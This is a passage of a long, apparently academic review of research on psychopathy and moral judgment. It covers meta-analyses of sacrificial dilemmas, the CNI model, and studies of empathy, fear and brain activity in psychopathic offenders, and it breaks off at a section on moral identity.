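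Psychopathic participants judged accidental harm more permissible than the other participants did. Perhaps the friend's death mattered little to them, so they considered only the innocent intention. Yet many moral philosophers would say that one should consider only the intention. If so, the psychopathic participants' answers were unusual but not mistaken, and they can't show that these participants didn't know right from wrong.

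Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, distinguished a victim's injury from the victim's fear. Someone might object to pushing the man off the bridge because he would be terrified, or only because they have learned not to injure people. Cardinale and Marsh expected psychopathic traits to weaken the objection to causing fear. They mention a sex offender who told an interviewer that he didn't really understand his victims' fear, because he had been frightened himself and hadn't found it unpleasant.

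In their first study, 40 students and local residents rated how acceptable it would be to say each of 100 sentences to another person. Some sentences, such as "You better watch your back", would frighten the listener, while others would cause anger, disgust, sadness or happiness. People who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire found the frightening sentences more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.35. Psychopathy scores were only weakly related to the importance participants gave to harm on another questionnaire, with a correlation of −0.13.

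With 40 participants, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.60 and the second anywhere from about −0.42 to 0.19. The study therefore did not establish that psychopathy is more strongly related to judgments about fear than to judgments about harm. Cardinale and Marsh also point out that the two questionnaires asked quite different kinds of question.

To make a fairer comparison, the researchers ran a second study with 39 participants, using eight stories in four versions each. The versions differed only in whether someone suffered an injury, a fright, both or neither. Psychopathic traits again affected judgments about causing fear but made little difference to judgments about physical harm. In a third study, judgments about causing fear predicted instrumental aggression, which people use to get something they want.

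These results fit Blair's idea that psychopathic people fail to learn from other people's distress, and they might explain why the trolley dilemmas reveal so little. But about two-thirds of the participants in the first two studies were women, and all were students or local residents. Offenders with high PCL-R scores might answer differently, and they would have more reason to disguise their opinions about causing fear in others.

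### Scales of moral reasoning

Another way to look for a defect is to use Kohlberg's scheme to score the reasons people give for their moral judgments. A callous person might give the usual verdict on a dilemma but consider only their own interests. If so, their reasons should score at the preconventional level, the lowest of the three.

Many later researchers replaced Kohlberg's interviews with the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in which people rank ready-made considerations by how much they matter to a dilemma. Its main result, the P score, is higher for people who favour postconventional considerations. Someone can get a high P score whether they think the husband should steal the drug because a life matters more than a law, or that he should not because theft undermines laws that protect everybody's rights.

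Early studies of moral reasoning in psychopaths disagreed. Koenigs and colleagues list two from the 1970s that found lower levels of moral reasoning, one from 1977 that found higher levels and two from the late 1980s that found no difference. Cima and colleagues also gave their participants a short moral reasoning scale. The psychopathic men averaged 276, the healthy men 286 and the other offenders 290, differences that could easily have arisen by chance.

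Cima and colleagues included the scale partly to check whether psychopathic men were lying in their answers to the dilemmas. It is a poor check because it uses questions such as how important it is not to steal, and a man who wanted to make a good impression could easily give the expected answer.

Intelligence complicates these comparisons because people have to understand an abstract principle to prefer it. In a 1996 study of 40 psychiatric patients by O'Kane and colleagues, people with more psychopathic traits reasoned at a lower level, but Hauser and colleagues report that differences in IQ entirely accounted for this. This is only one small study, but it shows how researchers who don't measure intelligence could mistake a difference in ability for a moral one.

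A low P score does not indicate moral blindness. Most adults never reach Kohlberg's postconventional level, and many of them are kind, honest people who believe the law should be obeyed because it is the law.

### Pooling the results

Most of these studies were small and their results conflicted, so it makes sense to combine them. In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) pooled 27 samples from 23 studies, covering 4,376 people. They counted more utilitarian answers to dilemmas and less advanced reasoning as atypical, so a positive correlation meant that people with more psychopathic traits gave more atypical answers.

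The overall correlation between psychopathy and people's answers was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.22. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. Even at the upper end of the interval, it would account for about 5%.

| Pooled result | Samples | Correlation | Share of variation |
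|---|---|---|---|
| All dilemmas and reasoning scales | 27 | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| Reasoning scales | 11 | 0.10 (not significant) | 1.0% |
| Published studies | 20 | 0.18 | 3.2% |
| Unpublished studies | 7 | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.1% |

A correlation of 0.14 is small. If people were divided at the median for psychopathic traits, about 54 or 55 in every 100 people in the upper half would give more atypical answers than the median, compared with 45 or 46 in the lower half. Guessing from someone's answers which half they were in would be only slightly more accurate than chance.

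The psychopathy scales and the moral tests are imperfect, which lowers the correlations between them. If each had a reliability of 0.8, which would be respectable, the correlation between the underlying traits would be about 0.18. Measurement error could therefore make a large relationship look small only if the tests were very unreliable.

The results also varied widely around the average, with correlations in individual samples ranging from −0.41 to 0.67. About 85% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Marshall and colleagues looked for the source of these differences but had too few studies to be confident about most of the possibilities. For example, the relationship was reversed in adolescents, but only two samples consisted of adolescents.

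The pooled results also don't support the theory about aversion to personal harm. If psychopathic people are more utilitarian because they mind less about hurting someone directly, psychopathy should correlate more strongly with utilitarian choices in personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, than in impersonal ones. The correlations were 0.06 for personal dilemmas and 0.09 for impersonal ones. Studies that reported only a total for both kinds averaged a higher correlation, 0.26, though it isn't clear why.

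The gap between the published and unpublished studies suggests that even 0.14 may be too high, because researchers may not have published disappointing results. But the difference between the two groups was not quite significant, and a standard statistical test for publication bias found none. Five of the seven unpublished samples used only reasoning scales, whereas most of the published samples used dilemmas, so the gap could partly reflect the choice of measure.

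A more serious limitation is that few of the participants resembled Brad or the men in Blair's study. Only about 8% belonged to samples in which an assessor had rated psychopathy. Nearly all the others were students or members of the public who had filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Only two samples, those of Cima and colleagues and Koenigs and colleagues, combined dilemmas with the PCL-R, and their average correlation of 0.19 was not significant. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that psychopathic traits make little difference to moral judgment in the general population. It is weak evidence about people with very high scores, because a deficit found only in them would hardly affect the pooled result.

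The small effect also makes little difference to the larger argument about emotion. If moral judgment depended heavily on the emotions that psychopathic people lack, we would expect these tests to show a larger effect. Marshall and colleagues think that psychopathic people may understand morality but not care about it, or may have learned which answers other people expect.

### Which concerns people call moral

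Marshall and colleagues also pooled results from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how relevant harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and purity are to deciding whether something is right or wrong. They analysed these results separately because people can reasonably disagree about how much each concern matters. For instance, political conservatives tend to give weight to all five, while liberals mainly stress harm and fairness.

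In nine samples with 4,294 people, those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26), fairness (−0.17), purity (−0.15) and authority (−0.14). The correlation for loyalty, −0.07, was not significant. Psychopathy accounted for almost 7% of the variation in concern about harm, about three times as much as in the main analysis. Marshall and colleagues caution that the correlation for harm was not significantly stronger than most of the others, so the lower concern may not be specific to harm.

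About half of these people came from one large online study, and most samples relied on psychopathy questionnaires. Someone who agrees on one questionnaire that other people's feelings don't bother him will probably say on the next that suffering is not very relevant to his moral decisions, so part of the correlation may come from asking nearly the same question twice. One sample avoids this problem. In 2011, Aharoni and two colleagues gave the moral questionnaire to 222 male prisoners with PCL-R ratings and again found that those with higher ratings were less concerned about harm and fairness.

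People who give these answers may still know that harm is wrong. A man can know that assault is immoral and still give the victim's suffering little weight when judging the assault.

### Why a "utilitarian" answer is a poor sign of a moral defect

The meta-analysis counted willingness to sacrifice one person as an atypical answer, but many thoughtful people would flip the switch in the trolley problem, and some would push the man. A utilitarian would say they are right. If so, psychopathic people who give the same answer are making better moral judgments in these dilemmas than people who refuse.

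In *The mismeasure of morals* (2011), Bartels and Pizarro used this awkward conclusion to challenge researchers who treated the utilitarian answer to the dilemmas as correct and other answers as errors. Among 208 students, those who preferred the utilitarian answer scored higher on psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people) and a measure of how meaningless life seemed to them.

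Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, found that people who gave more utilitarian answers were also more lenient about wrongdoing in business. Someone who wanted to do the most good for everybody would have no reason to excuse much of this wrongdoing. Some people apparently approve of pushing the man because they have few objections to bad behaviour in general.

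When someone says yes to killing one person to save five, the answer is ambiguous. She may care a lot about saving the five, have little objection to killing, or prefer doing something to doing nothing. The CNI model separates these influences into sensitivity to **c**onsequences, sensitivity to **n**orms and a general preference for **i**naction.

According to the model, consequences determine a person's answer with probability *C*. If they don't, a moral norm determines it with probability *N*. If neither does, the person declines to act with probability *I* and otherwise acts. Researchers estimate these probabilities by presenting dilemmas in four versions, which differ in whether a norm forbids or requires the act and whether the act does more good than harm or the reverse.

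The table gives the formula for each version and applies it to two imaginary people. Person A often attends to both consequences and norms (*C* = 0.5, *N* = 0.6, *I* = 0.5). Person B pays a little attention to consequences and none to norms (*C* = 0.2, *N* = 0, *I* = 0.5).

| Version of the dilemma | Probability of acting | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, which does more good than harm | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 60% | 60% |
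| Norm forbids the act, which does more harm than good | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 10% | 40% |
| Norm requires the act, which does more good than harm | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 90% | 60% |
| Norm requires the act, which does more harm than good | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 40% | 40% |

The footbridge dilemma belongs in the top row, where A and B give the same answers. But when killing someone would do more harm than good, B is four times as likely as A to do it. A researcher who used only dilemmas like the footbridge would consider A and B equally utilitarian and miss the most important difference between them.

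Luke, Neumann and Gawronski (2021), in *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, applied the model to 443 people in a preregistered study. People with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms, especially if they scored high on the interpersonal and affective facets. Psychopathic traits were not reliably related to sensitivity to consequences or to the preference for inaction. People high in psychopathy are therefore somewhat more like B, in that they object less to killing the one person but are no more concerned about the five on the track.

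Later studies mostly support this. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research with the model, describes the link between psychopathy and lower sensitivity to norms as very robust. In some American and British samples, people with more psychopathic traits were also less sensitive to consequences, but this was not true in other samples. In *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths*, a study of 869 people in China, psychopathy correlated at 0.12 with utilitarian answers scored in the traditional way, which is close to the pooled result. When the researchers used a related method to separate the two inclinations, psychopathy correlated at −0.02 with the utilitarian inclination and −0.15 with the deontological one.

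The pattern also appears when people judge others' actions rather than say what they would do themselves. In *When the killing has been done*, participants judged killings that someone else had already committed. Those with more psychopathic traits found all the killings more appropriate, including selfish ones, and were particularly understanding of selfish killings of people who need not have died.

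These results make it hard to accept that people with psychopathic traits judge exactly as others do, but they don't show that such people are ignorant of moral norms. In the model, someone who knew that killing was wrong but didn't much mind and someone who saw nothing wrong with it would both be less sensitive to norms. These two explanations are even harder to separate in the studies by Cima and colleagues and Koenigs and colleagues, which asked "Would you?" rather than "Is it wrong?" about each dilemma. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) suggests that the two questions can get different answers. Most of the work with the CNI model also used online volunteers or students, few of whom are likely to score 30 on the PCL-R.

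## Laboratory measures of emotion and empathy in psychopathy

Psychopathic offenders give fairly ordinary answers on most tests of moral judgment. This counts against sentimentalism only if they also feel much less emotion than other people. A practised liar can mislead a PCL-R assessor about his feelings, so psychologists have looked for measures of emotion that are harder to fake, or that at least don't depend on an assessor's impression.

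| Method | What the researcher does | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Passes a tiny current between electrodes on the fingers | Sweating, a sign of arousal | Fear, anger and excitement all make people sweat |
| Startle | Plays a burst of noise while someone looks at a picture | How hard the person blinks, which is usually harder when the picture is unpleasant | A blink gives no information about conscious feeling |
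| Fear conditioning | Repeatedly follows a harmless signal with pain or a shock | Whether the signal alone comes to produce a bodily reaction | The person may not have paid attention to the signal |
| Face recognition | Shows faces and asks which emotion each expresses | Knowledge of what other people feel | A correct answer requires no feeling |
| Functional MRI | Compares blood oxygen in the brain during two tasks | Which regions are more active in one task than in the other | Each region has many functions |

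None of these methods measures guilt, which matters more to conscience than fear does. A weak reaction to danger or to another person's pain makes it plausible that someone feels little guilt, but does not establish it.

### Sweat, blinks and learned fear

In *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, Shane and Groat (2018) describe weak emotional experience as perhaps the most widely reported finding in research on psychopathy. They also cite reviews in which some studies found no relationship between the two and others found the opposite relationship.

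In 1997, Blair and colleagues published the skin conductance study most relevant to conscience. They showed 18 psychopathic and 18 other prisoners slides of people in distress, threatening things and neutral objects. The psychopathic men sweated less than the others when they saw people in distress, but the groups did not differ in their reactions to the threats. This fits Blair's hypothesis about moral learning, which concerns other people's suffering rather than danger to oneself. But the samples were small, and the men were adults, so the result does not establish how they reacted as children.

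Christopher Patrick and colleagues measured startle in 54 imprisoned sex offenders in 1993. Most of the men, like students, blinked harder at a sudden noise when looking at an unpleasant picture than when looking at a pleasant one, but the psychopathic men did not. This difference was associated with the emotional traits of psychopathy rather than with antisocial behaviour. Yet the psychopathic men sweated as much as the others when they saw the pictures and described their feelings in much the same way. A study that measured only skin conductance would therefore have found their emotional responses normal.

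In a 2005 conditioning experiment, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues showed ten psychopathic offenders and ten healthy men pictures of faces, some of which came just before a painful pressure. Both groups learned which faces preceded the pain, but only the healthy men began to sweat when they saw them. The psychopathic men's response looks like a small-scale version of knowing that an act is wrong without being moved by that knowledge. With ten men in each group, the result is only suggestive.

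In a 2016 analysis of pooled research, Sylco Hoppenbrouwers and two colleagues objected that researchers had used "fear" to mean several different things. They found evidence that psychopathic people are worse at detecting and responding to threats, but much less evidence that they consciously feel less afraid. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019), a meta-analysis of studies of male offenders, examined the two broad factors of the PCL-R separately. It recommends that researchers keep doing this, because callousness and an antisocial way of life may have different causes.

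Even if a weak response to threat were well established in psychopathy, its effect on conscience would be unclear. According to the low-fear hypothesis of the American psychologist David Lykken, people with psychopathy feel too little fear for ordinary socialization to work. A child who isn't afraid of punishment has less reason to learn the rules. But that child could still be upset by making someone cry, and would then have one ingredient of conscience without another.

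### Recognising a feeling and sharing it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, working out what another person feels or thinks, from affective empathy, feeling something in response. According to a popular account, people with psychopathy have cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy. This would explain how a swindler can tell what his victim hopes for and feel nothing about disappointing her.

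Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, pooled 142 results from 42 studies of 7,463 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits did worse on tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to others. The account above predicts that psychopathic people should do well on these tests. The impairment did not depend significantly on whether participants were offenders or members of the public, or on whether they had to infer a thought or an emotion. It was greater for the interpersonal and affective traits than for the antisocial ones.

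In one common test, people choose a word for the mental state expressed in a photograph of someone's eyes. Critics say it mainly tests whether people recognise expressions or know the words. Song and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with only tasks that required participants to represent a mental state and keep it apart from their own, and they still found the impairment. They left out ordinary tests of face recognition because they regarded recognising an emotion as a separate ability from theory of mind. A 2012 meta-analysis of emotion recognition, mostly from faces, found that people with psychopathic traits did worse at that too, and not only with fear and sadness, the emotions that matter most in Blair's hypothesis.

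These results show that the popular account is too simple, but they don't rule out a larger deficit in affective empathy. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin’s role* (Ferreira-Nascimento, Freire and Prata, 2025) still associates weak affective empathy with callous and manipulative traits, and weak cognitive empathy more with antisocial traits. The second association is hard to reconcile with Song and colleagues' finding.

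Individual studies of prisoners also conflict. In one imaging study, men with high psychopathy scores were better than others at identifying how the recipient of a kind or cruel act felt. In another, high scorers were worse at working out when someone would feel afraid, happy or sad. The tasks could explain the difference, since the first study used short clips that showed the act and its recipient.

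Some of the difficulty in recognising emotions may not be specific to psychopathy. In *Empathic competencies in violent offenders*, Seidel, Pfabigan and colleagues (2013) tested three parts of empathy in 30 violent offenders, chosen for violence rather than for high PCL-R scores, and 30 healthy men: recognising emotions, taking another's perspective, and responding emotionally to situations. The offenders were less accurate than the healthy men only at recognising emotions. Researchers who compare psychopathic prisoners with people who have never been to prison could mistake this difference for an effect of psychopathy.

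People can also understand others without trying to. In 2018, Lindsay Drayton and colleagues had prisoners count the dots on the walls of a pictured room. Sometimes a cartoon figure in the room could see fewer dots than the prisoners could, which usually slows people down even when the figure's view is irrelevant. It slowed the psychopathic men less, although they could report the figure's view when asked. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites this as evidence that they can take another person's perspective deliberately but don't do so automatically.

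### Empathy on request

Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) applied the same distinction to feeling. They had 18 psychopathic offenders brought from secure institutions to a scanner in Groningen, the Netherlands, and compared them with 26 other men. The Medical Xpress article *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes the experiment's three parts.

Participants first watched clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers asked them to watch as they would a favourite film. Participants then saw the same clips again and tried to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, an experimenter touched or slapped the participants' own hands to identify the brain regions each man used when he had such experiences himself.

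When the psychopathic men simply watched, these regions were less active than in the comparison group, but the difference almost disappeared when the men tried to empathize. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopathy may involve a weaker tendency to empathize rather than an inability to do so. They suggested this might help explain how the same person can charm a victim and then hurt her without apparent discomfort, but they did not test whether psychopathic people turn empathy on when it is useful.

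The study was too small to show that the difference vanished. Groups of this size gave it a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so a moderate difference could have remained. The meaning of the brain activity is also uncertain. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, calls Meffert and colleagues' interpretation somewhat speculative because the findings are purely neural. A man who concentrates on what a slap feels like might activate the brain regions he uses to feel one without feeling sorry for the person slapped.

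Shane and Groat raised a similar worry and tried to address it by asking people about their own emotions. They scanned 67 people on probation or parole in Albuquerque, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Participants saw 54 unpleasant and 18 neutral pictures. Before each one, they were told to watch naturally, increase their emotional response or decrease it. Afterwards they rated how strongly they had reacted.

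When participants viewed unpleasant pictures naturally, those with high psychopathy scores showed less activity than the others in most of the brain regions examined. When they tried to react more strongly, activity rose in several of these regions, as it did in the other groups, and their ratings roughly matched their brain activity. This makes it less likely that they were only imagining someone else's state. But brain regions that respond to emotion also respond to mental effort, and participants knew what the researchers wanted them to report. Shane and Groat noted that earlier studies had covered only empathy, and that nobody knew whether psychopathic people could deliberately feel guilt. Their study doesn't answer that question, because participants looking at unpleasant pictures have done nothing wrong.

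Asking people to think about someone else does not always remove the difference. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* describes a study in which prisoners saw pictures of bodily injuries and imagined them happening either to themselves or to someone else. When the men imagined someone else, those with more of the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and the insula, a region involved in feeling pain and disgust. Meffert's participants were also asked to think about another person. Perhaps the results differ because trying to feel what someone feels takes more effort than picturing an accident. Otherwise they are difficult to reconcile.

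If Meffert and colleagues are right, psychopathic offenders are a poor example of people without emotion. A sentimentalist could then argue that these offenders make normal moral judgments because they can summon enough feeling when a psychologist asks them to judge. An offender who seldom does so unprompted might give normal answers in a laboratory and still not think about his victim during a robbery.

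### Brain scans during moral judgment

Other researchers have scanned people while they made moral judgments. In the largest such study described here, 245 men in prisons in New Mexico and Wisconsin saw 150 words or phrases and pressed a button to classify each as wrong or not. A third were clearly wrong, such as murder and slavery; a third were clearly not wrong, such as charity; and a third were controversial, such as euthanasia.

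Men with higher PCL-R scores more often classified the clearly wrong items as not wrong. This tendency was associated with an impulsive and antisocial way of life rather than with the interpersonal and affective traits, the reverse of what one would expect if callousness damaged moral judgment. The researchers considered whether antisocial behaviour itself might explain the answers. This seems plausible, since someone who often steals has a reason to think stealing is acceptable.

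In the 237 men with usable scans, those with higher PCL-R scores showed a smaller difference in activity between wrong and acceptable items in the anterior cingulate cortex, which has roles in emotion and in noticing errors. Activity for the wrong items compared with a resting baseline was unrelated to PCL-R scores, so the smaller difference does not mean that high scorers reacted less to wrongdoing. High scorers also had weaker activity in two other regions when they considered controversial items. Activity in the amygdala, which is central to Blair's theory, did not differ.

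Mixed results like these are common. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 MRI studies of the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where several theories locate the cause of psychopathy. Of 1,573 statistical tests, 85.4% found no significant relationship with psychopathy. The significant differences were widely scattered, and earlier meta-analyses had disagreed about whether one part of this area is overactive or underactive.

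Lenzen, Donges and colleagues (2021) reached a more positive conclusion in *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*. Their exploratory meta-analysis found unusual activity during moral tasks in several regions, including the amygdala. The two conclusions are partly compatible, because this type of meta-analysis identifies places where reported differences cluster. Studies that find no difference in the amygdala contribute no locations there, whereas Deming and colleagues counted every null result.

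Even a reliable difference in brain activity would not show whether someone feels less. In *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy*, 11 imprisoned psychopaths had weaker amygdala activity than 18 healthy people while working out what others felt, but the psychopaths did no worse on the task overall. They may have reached the same answers by relying less on emotion. Or the test may have been too easy, or the samples too small, to show a difference in performance.

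### Attention instead of feeling

Suppose people press a button to win money, and their wins gradually turn into losses. Most people pause after a loss, but psychopathic people do so less. A low-fear theorist would say that the loss doesn't bother them. The psychologist Joseph Newman proposed instead that once psychopathic people have settled on a way of responding, they are so intent on their goal that they have difficulty adjusting their response to information outside their main focus. This is called the response modulation hypothesis.

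A victim's distress is often outside the offender's focus of attention. A thief intent on a handbag may not notice the owner's frightened face, though he might react normally if he attended to it. In 2010, Newman and colleagues warned prisoners that they might receive a shock after a red letter but not after a green one. Highly psychopathic men were as jumpy as the others at the threatening letters when the task was to report the letter's colour, but less jumpy than the others when they had to report something else about it. Low fear alone does not easily explain this, because the threat was the same in both conditions.

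The hypothesis also predicts difficulties on tasks without emotional content. Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, pooled 94 samples with 7,340 participants and found such difficulties on both neutral and emotional tasks. The overall correlation with psychopathy was 0.20, meaning psychopathy accounted for about 4% of the variation in performance. They also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true relationship could be weaker. They doubt that the hypothesis, at least in its present form, can explain psychopathy as a whole, because it conflicts with several replicated findings.

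In *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015) tested the role of attention by scanning the brains of 88 male prisoners as they watched scenes of people harming or helping each other. The men were first asked whether a scene took place indoors, and later whether the action was wrong. If inattention fully explained the differences in brain activity linked to psychopathy, the second question should have removed them, since it directed every man's attention to the harm.

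Asking participants to judge whether the action was wrong did not remove the differences between high and low scorers. When participants answered the indoor question, the groups differed mainly in areas outside the amygdala, and high scorers had more activity in the insula. When they judged whether the action was wrong, high scorers' amygdala and part of their anterior cingulate cortex responded less to harm. Both groups were equally accurate on both questions. The study used a lenient statistical threshold that allows more false positives than current standards do, so the findings for specific regions may not replicate. Even so, the results do not support the attention theory's central prediction.

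Shane has suggested that psychopathic people may be able to react emotionally but are not motivated to make the effort. This would also explain why instructions help. It is hard to test this idea against the attention theory, because telling someone to empathize both directs his attention to the victim and gives him a reason to try.

Which explanation is right may not matter much for moral development. A boy who never notices that his victim is crying misses the same lesson as a boy who notices and feels nothing, so Blair's hypothesis could hold even if the original problem is one of attention. The difference matters more for treatment, and for what an adult could feel if he paid attention to another person's distress.

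### Counting the results

The review by Larsen and colleagues (2025) is the most direct challenge to the premise that psychopathic people lack empathy. It covered 66 studies, with 5,711 participants, in which researchers assessed psychopathy with Hare's checklists and tested either empathy, mostly with questionnaires, or emotion recognition. Of the 1,672 reported effects, 182 (10.89%) were statistically significant. Larsen and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that psychopathic people differ from others in empathic capacity.

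By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. If psychopathy were unrelated to empathy, about 84 of the 1,672 results should therefore have been significant, but 182 were, more than twice as many. If the results were independent of one another, chance would usually produce between about 66 and 101 significant results, and almost never 182.

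But the results are not independent, because the average study reported about 25 of them on the same 87 or so people. One unusual sample could therefore produce many significant results. The expected number would still be 84, but the actual number could be much further from it. In the extreme case where the 25 results in each study were either all significant or all non-significant, a count of 170 would not be very surprising. The count would be higher still if researchers tried several analyses and reported the most striking ones.

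The count is also little help in estimating how large an effect might be. The table gives the chance that a study of 87 people would find a significant correlation, for different values of the true correlation.

| True correlation | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 15% |
| 0.20 | 46% |
| 0.30 | 81% |

Larsen and colleagues found that roughly 11% of results were significant. A true correlation of about 0.08 on every test would produce that rate, and so would a correlation of 0.20 on one test in seven and no correlation on the rest. The finding is therefore consistent with a small deficit, or with a moderate one confined to certain tests. It is very hard to reconcile with a large deficit on most of these tests, because most of the results should then have been significant.

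Larsen and colleagues also found that 10.7% of results were significant in studies with high statistical power, compared with 18.6% in those with low power, according to Palo Alto University. A real effect should show up more often in high-power studies, so this pattern suggests that some of the positive findings in low-power studies are false. In Deming and colleagues' review of brain scans, high-power studies had marginally fewer null results, so this argument does not apply to the imaging research.

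Larsen and colleagues counted results instead of pooling them because they estimated that about half the data for a meta-analysis would have been missing or guesswork. More than a third of the studies had not fully reported the statistics needed, and researchers had left out more than a fifth of their test results. These gaps are a good reason to distrust a pooled figure, particularly as researchers are more likely to leave out results that show no effect, but counting is still not a good way to detect small effects.

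Researchers who think the deficit is real can point to meta-analyses that did pool results, such as Song and colleagues' work on theory of mind. They also cite Campos and Pasion's *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, which found that different psychopathic traits relate differently to cognitive and affective empathy. If so, total PCL-R scores can hide a deficit. Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues describe research linking callous traits to weak amygdala responses to distress and antisocial traits to strong ones. In a man with both kinds of traits, the two tendencies could cancel out. This reply is reasonable, but testing traits separately also gives researchers more relationships to test and so more chances of finding one by luck.

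A better reply, I think the evidence suggests, concerns what the tests ask for.

Participants in a recognition test are told to look at a face and name the emotion, so the test measures what they can do when directed. Meffert and colleagues also found little difference in psychopathic men who were told to empathize. The difference appeared when nobody asked them to, and a recognition test cannot detect that. The two kinds of test in the review also exclude startle, conditioning and skin conductance. Larsen and colleagues may therefore be right that the capacity for empathy is mostly intact, while psychopathic people may use it less often.

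### What the checklist already assumes

The PCL-R counts callousness towards its score, so a high score is not evidence that psychopaths are callous. Empathy questionnaires have much the same problem, because they ask people to describe traits the assessor has already asked about. In *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits*, Mayer (2018) found no systematic impairment across several measures of empathy in violent offenders, but those with high psychopathy scores reported less empathy.

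Measures of sweating and blinking avoid this circularity because they play no part in the PCL-R score. If assessors judged callousness accurately, high scorers should do worse on any valid test of empathy. Larsen and colleagues take the many null results to mean that clinicians cannot tell who lacks empathy. But the results could equally mean that the tests are at fault, and Larsen and colleagues say that many of the tests have doubtful or unknown validity.

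Explanations of crime can also be circular. An assessor may score a man as callous after reading that he beat his partner and then went out for a drink. If a psychologist later explains the beating by his callousness, she has only described it again. To explain it, she would need evidence of callousness from another part of his life or from the laboratory.

Larsen also disputes the belief that psychopaths profoundly lack moral values. He cites the pooled results on moral judgment and a 2020 review he wrote with Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths, which examined research on whether people with high checklist scores are dangerous, untreatable and without conscience. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, he even says that science has never documented a clear case of a psychopath who fits all the common descriptions.

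That is a fair objection to the psychopath of crime fiction, but less so to a scale on which people differ by degree, since low empathy can have effects even when it is above zero. It is a more serious problem for the philosophical argument, which requires someone who feels no guilt, or almost none, and still makes sincere moral judgments. A high PCL-R total does not identify such a person. Researchers would have a better chance of finding one if they chose participants for weak reactions to other people's distress, measured repeatedly and in more than one way, and then tested their moral judgment.

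## Studies of what people with psychopathic traits choose to do

Cima and colleagues claim that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. This is a claim about motivation, which answers to imaginary dilemmas cannot test. Some researchers have come closer to testing it by asking people what they would do as well as what is right. Others have given people the chance to share real money or to win it by cheating.

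### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you?"

In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Sébastien Tassy and colleagues gave 102 French students ten sacrificial dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are approaching 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system can divert the fumes to a room where one patient is asleep. For each dilemma, the students said whether the proposed action was acceptable and whether they would do it. They also filled in the Levenson scale, a questionnaire about psychopathic traits.

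Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice the one person, but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. The link with choice came from callous and manipulative traits rather than impulsive ones. Students who scored ten points higher on the callous traits, a difference of nearly two standard deviations, had about 1.5 times the odds of choosing the sacrifice. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing it to about 60%.

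This pattern is only weak evidence that psychopathic traits reduce motivation without affecting judgment. The relationship between total scores and choice was barely significant (p = 0.048), and Tassy and colleagues did not test whether traits affected choice more than judgment. For the callous traits, the margin of error for the effect on judgment is wide enough that it could be as large as the effect on choice.

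A student who says she would divert the fumes is not necessarily going against her own judgment, since she may think it is the right thing to do. Students who called an act unacceptable but said they would do it anyway would be clearer evidence of a gap between judgment and choice, but Tassy and colleagues do not report how many there were.

The largest gap between judgment and choice appeared in the half of the dilemmas where the potential victim was a relative, such as a cousin. Kinship hardly changed what students found acceptable, but it cut the odds that they would make the sacrifice to about a third. Psychopathic traits did not significantly alter their reluctance to sacrifice a relative.

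Pletti and colleagues also linked psychopathic traits to choices but not to judgments, according to *Rational, emotional, or both?*. But Glenn, Koleva and colleagues (2010) did find a link to judgments. In *Moral identity in psychopathy*, they asked 214 visitors to a research website whether such sacrifices were "morally appropriate", and those with more psychopathic traits said yes more often. Tassy and colleagues suggest that Cima and colleagues found no difference because they asked for a judgment, but Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you?", which is a question about choice.

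### Moral identity

Glenn and colleagues were mainly interested in moral identity, which is how much people see traits such as honesty and kindness as central to who they are. Someone who thinks of herself as honest has a reason not to lie even when nobody would find out. If people with psychopathic traits don't see moral traits as central to who they are, they may lack one of the usual motives for doing what they judge right.

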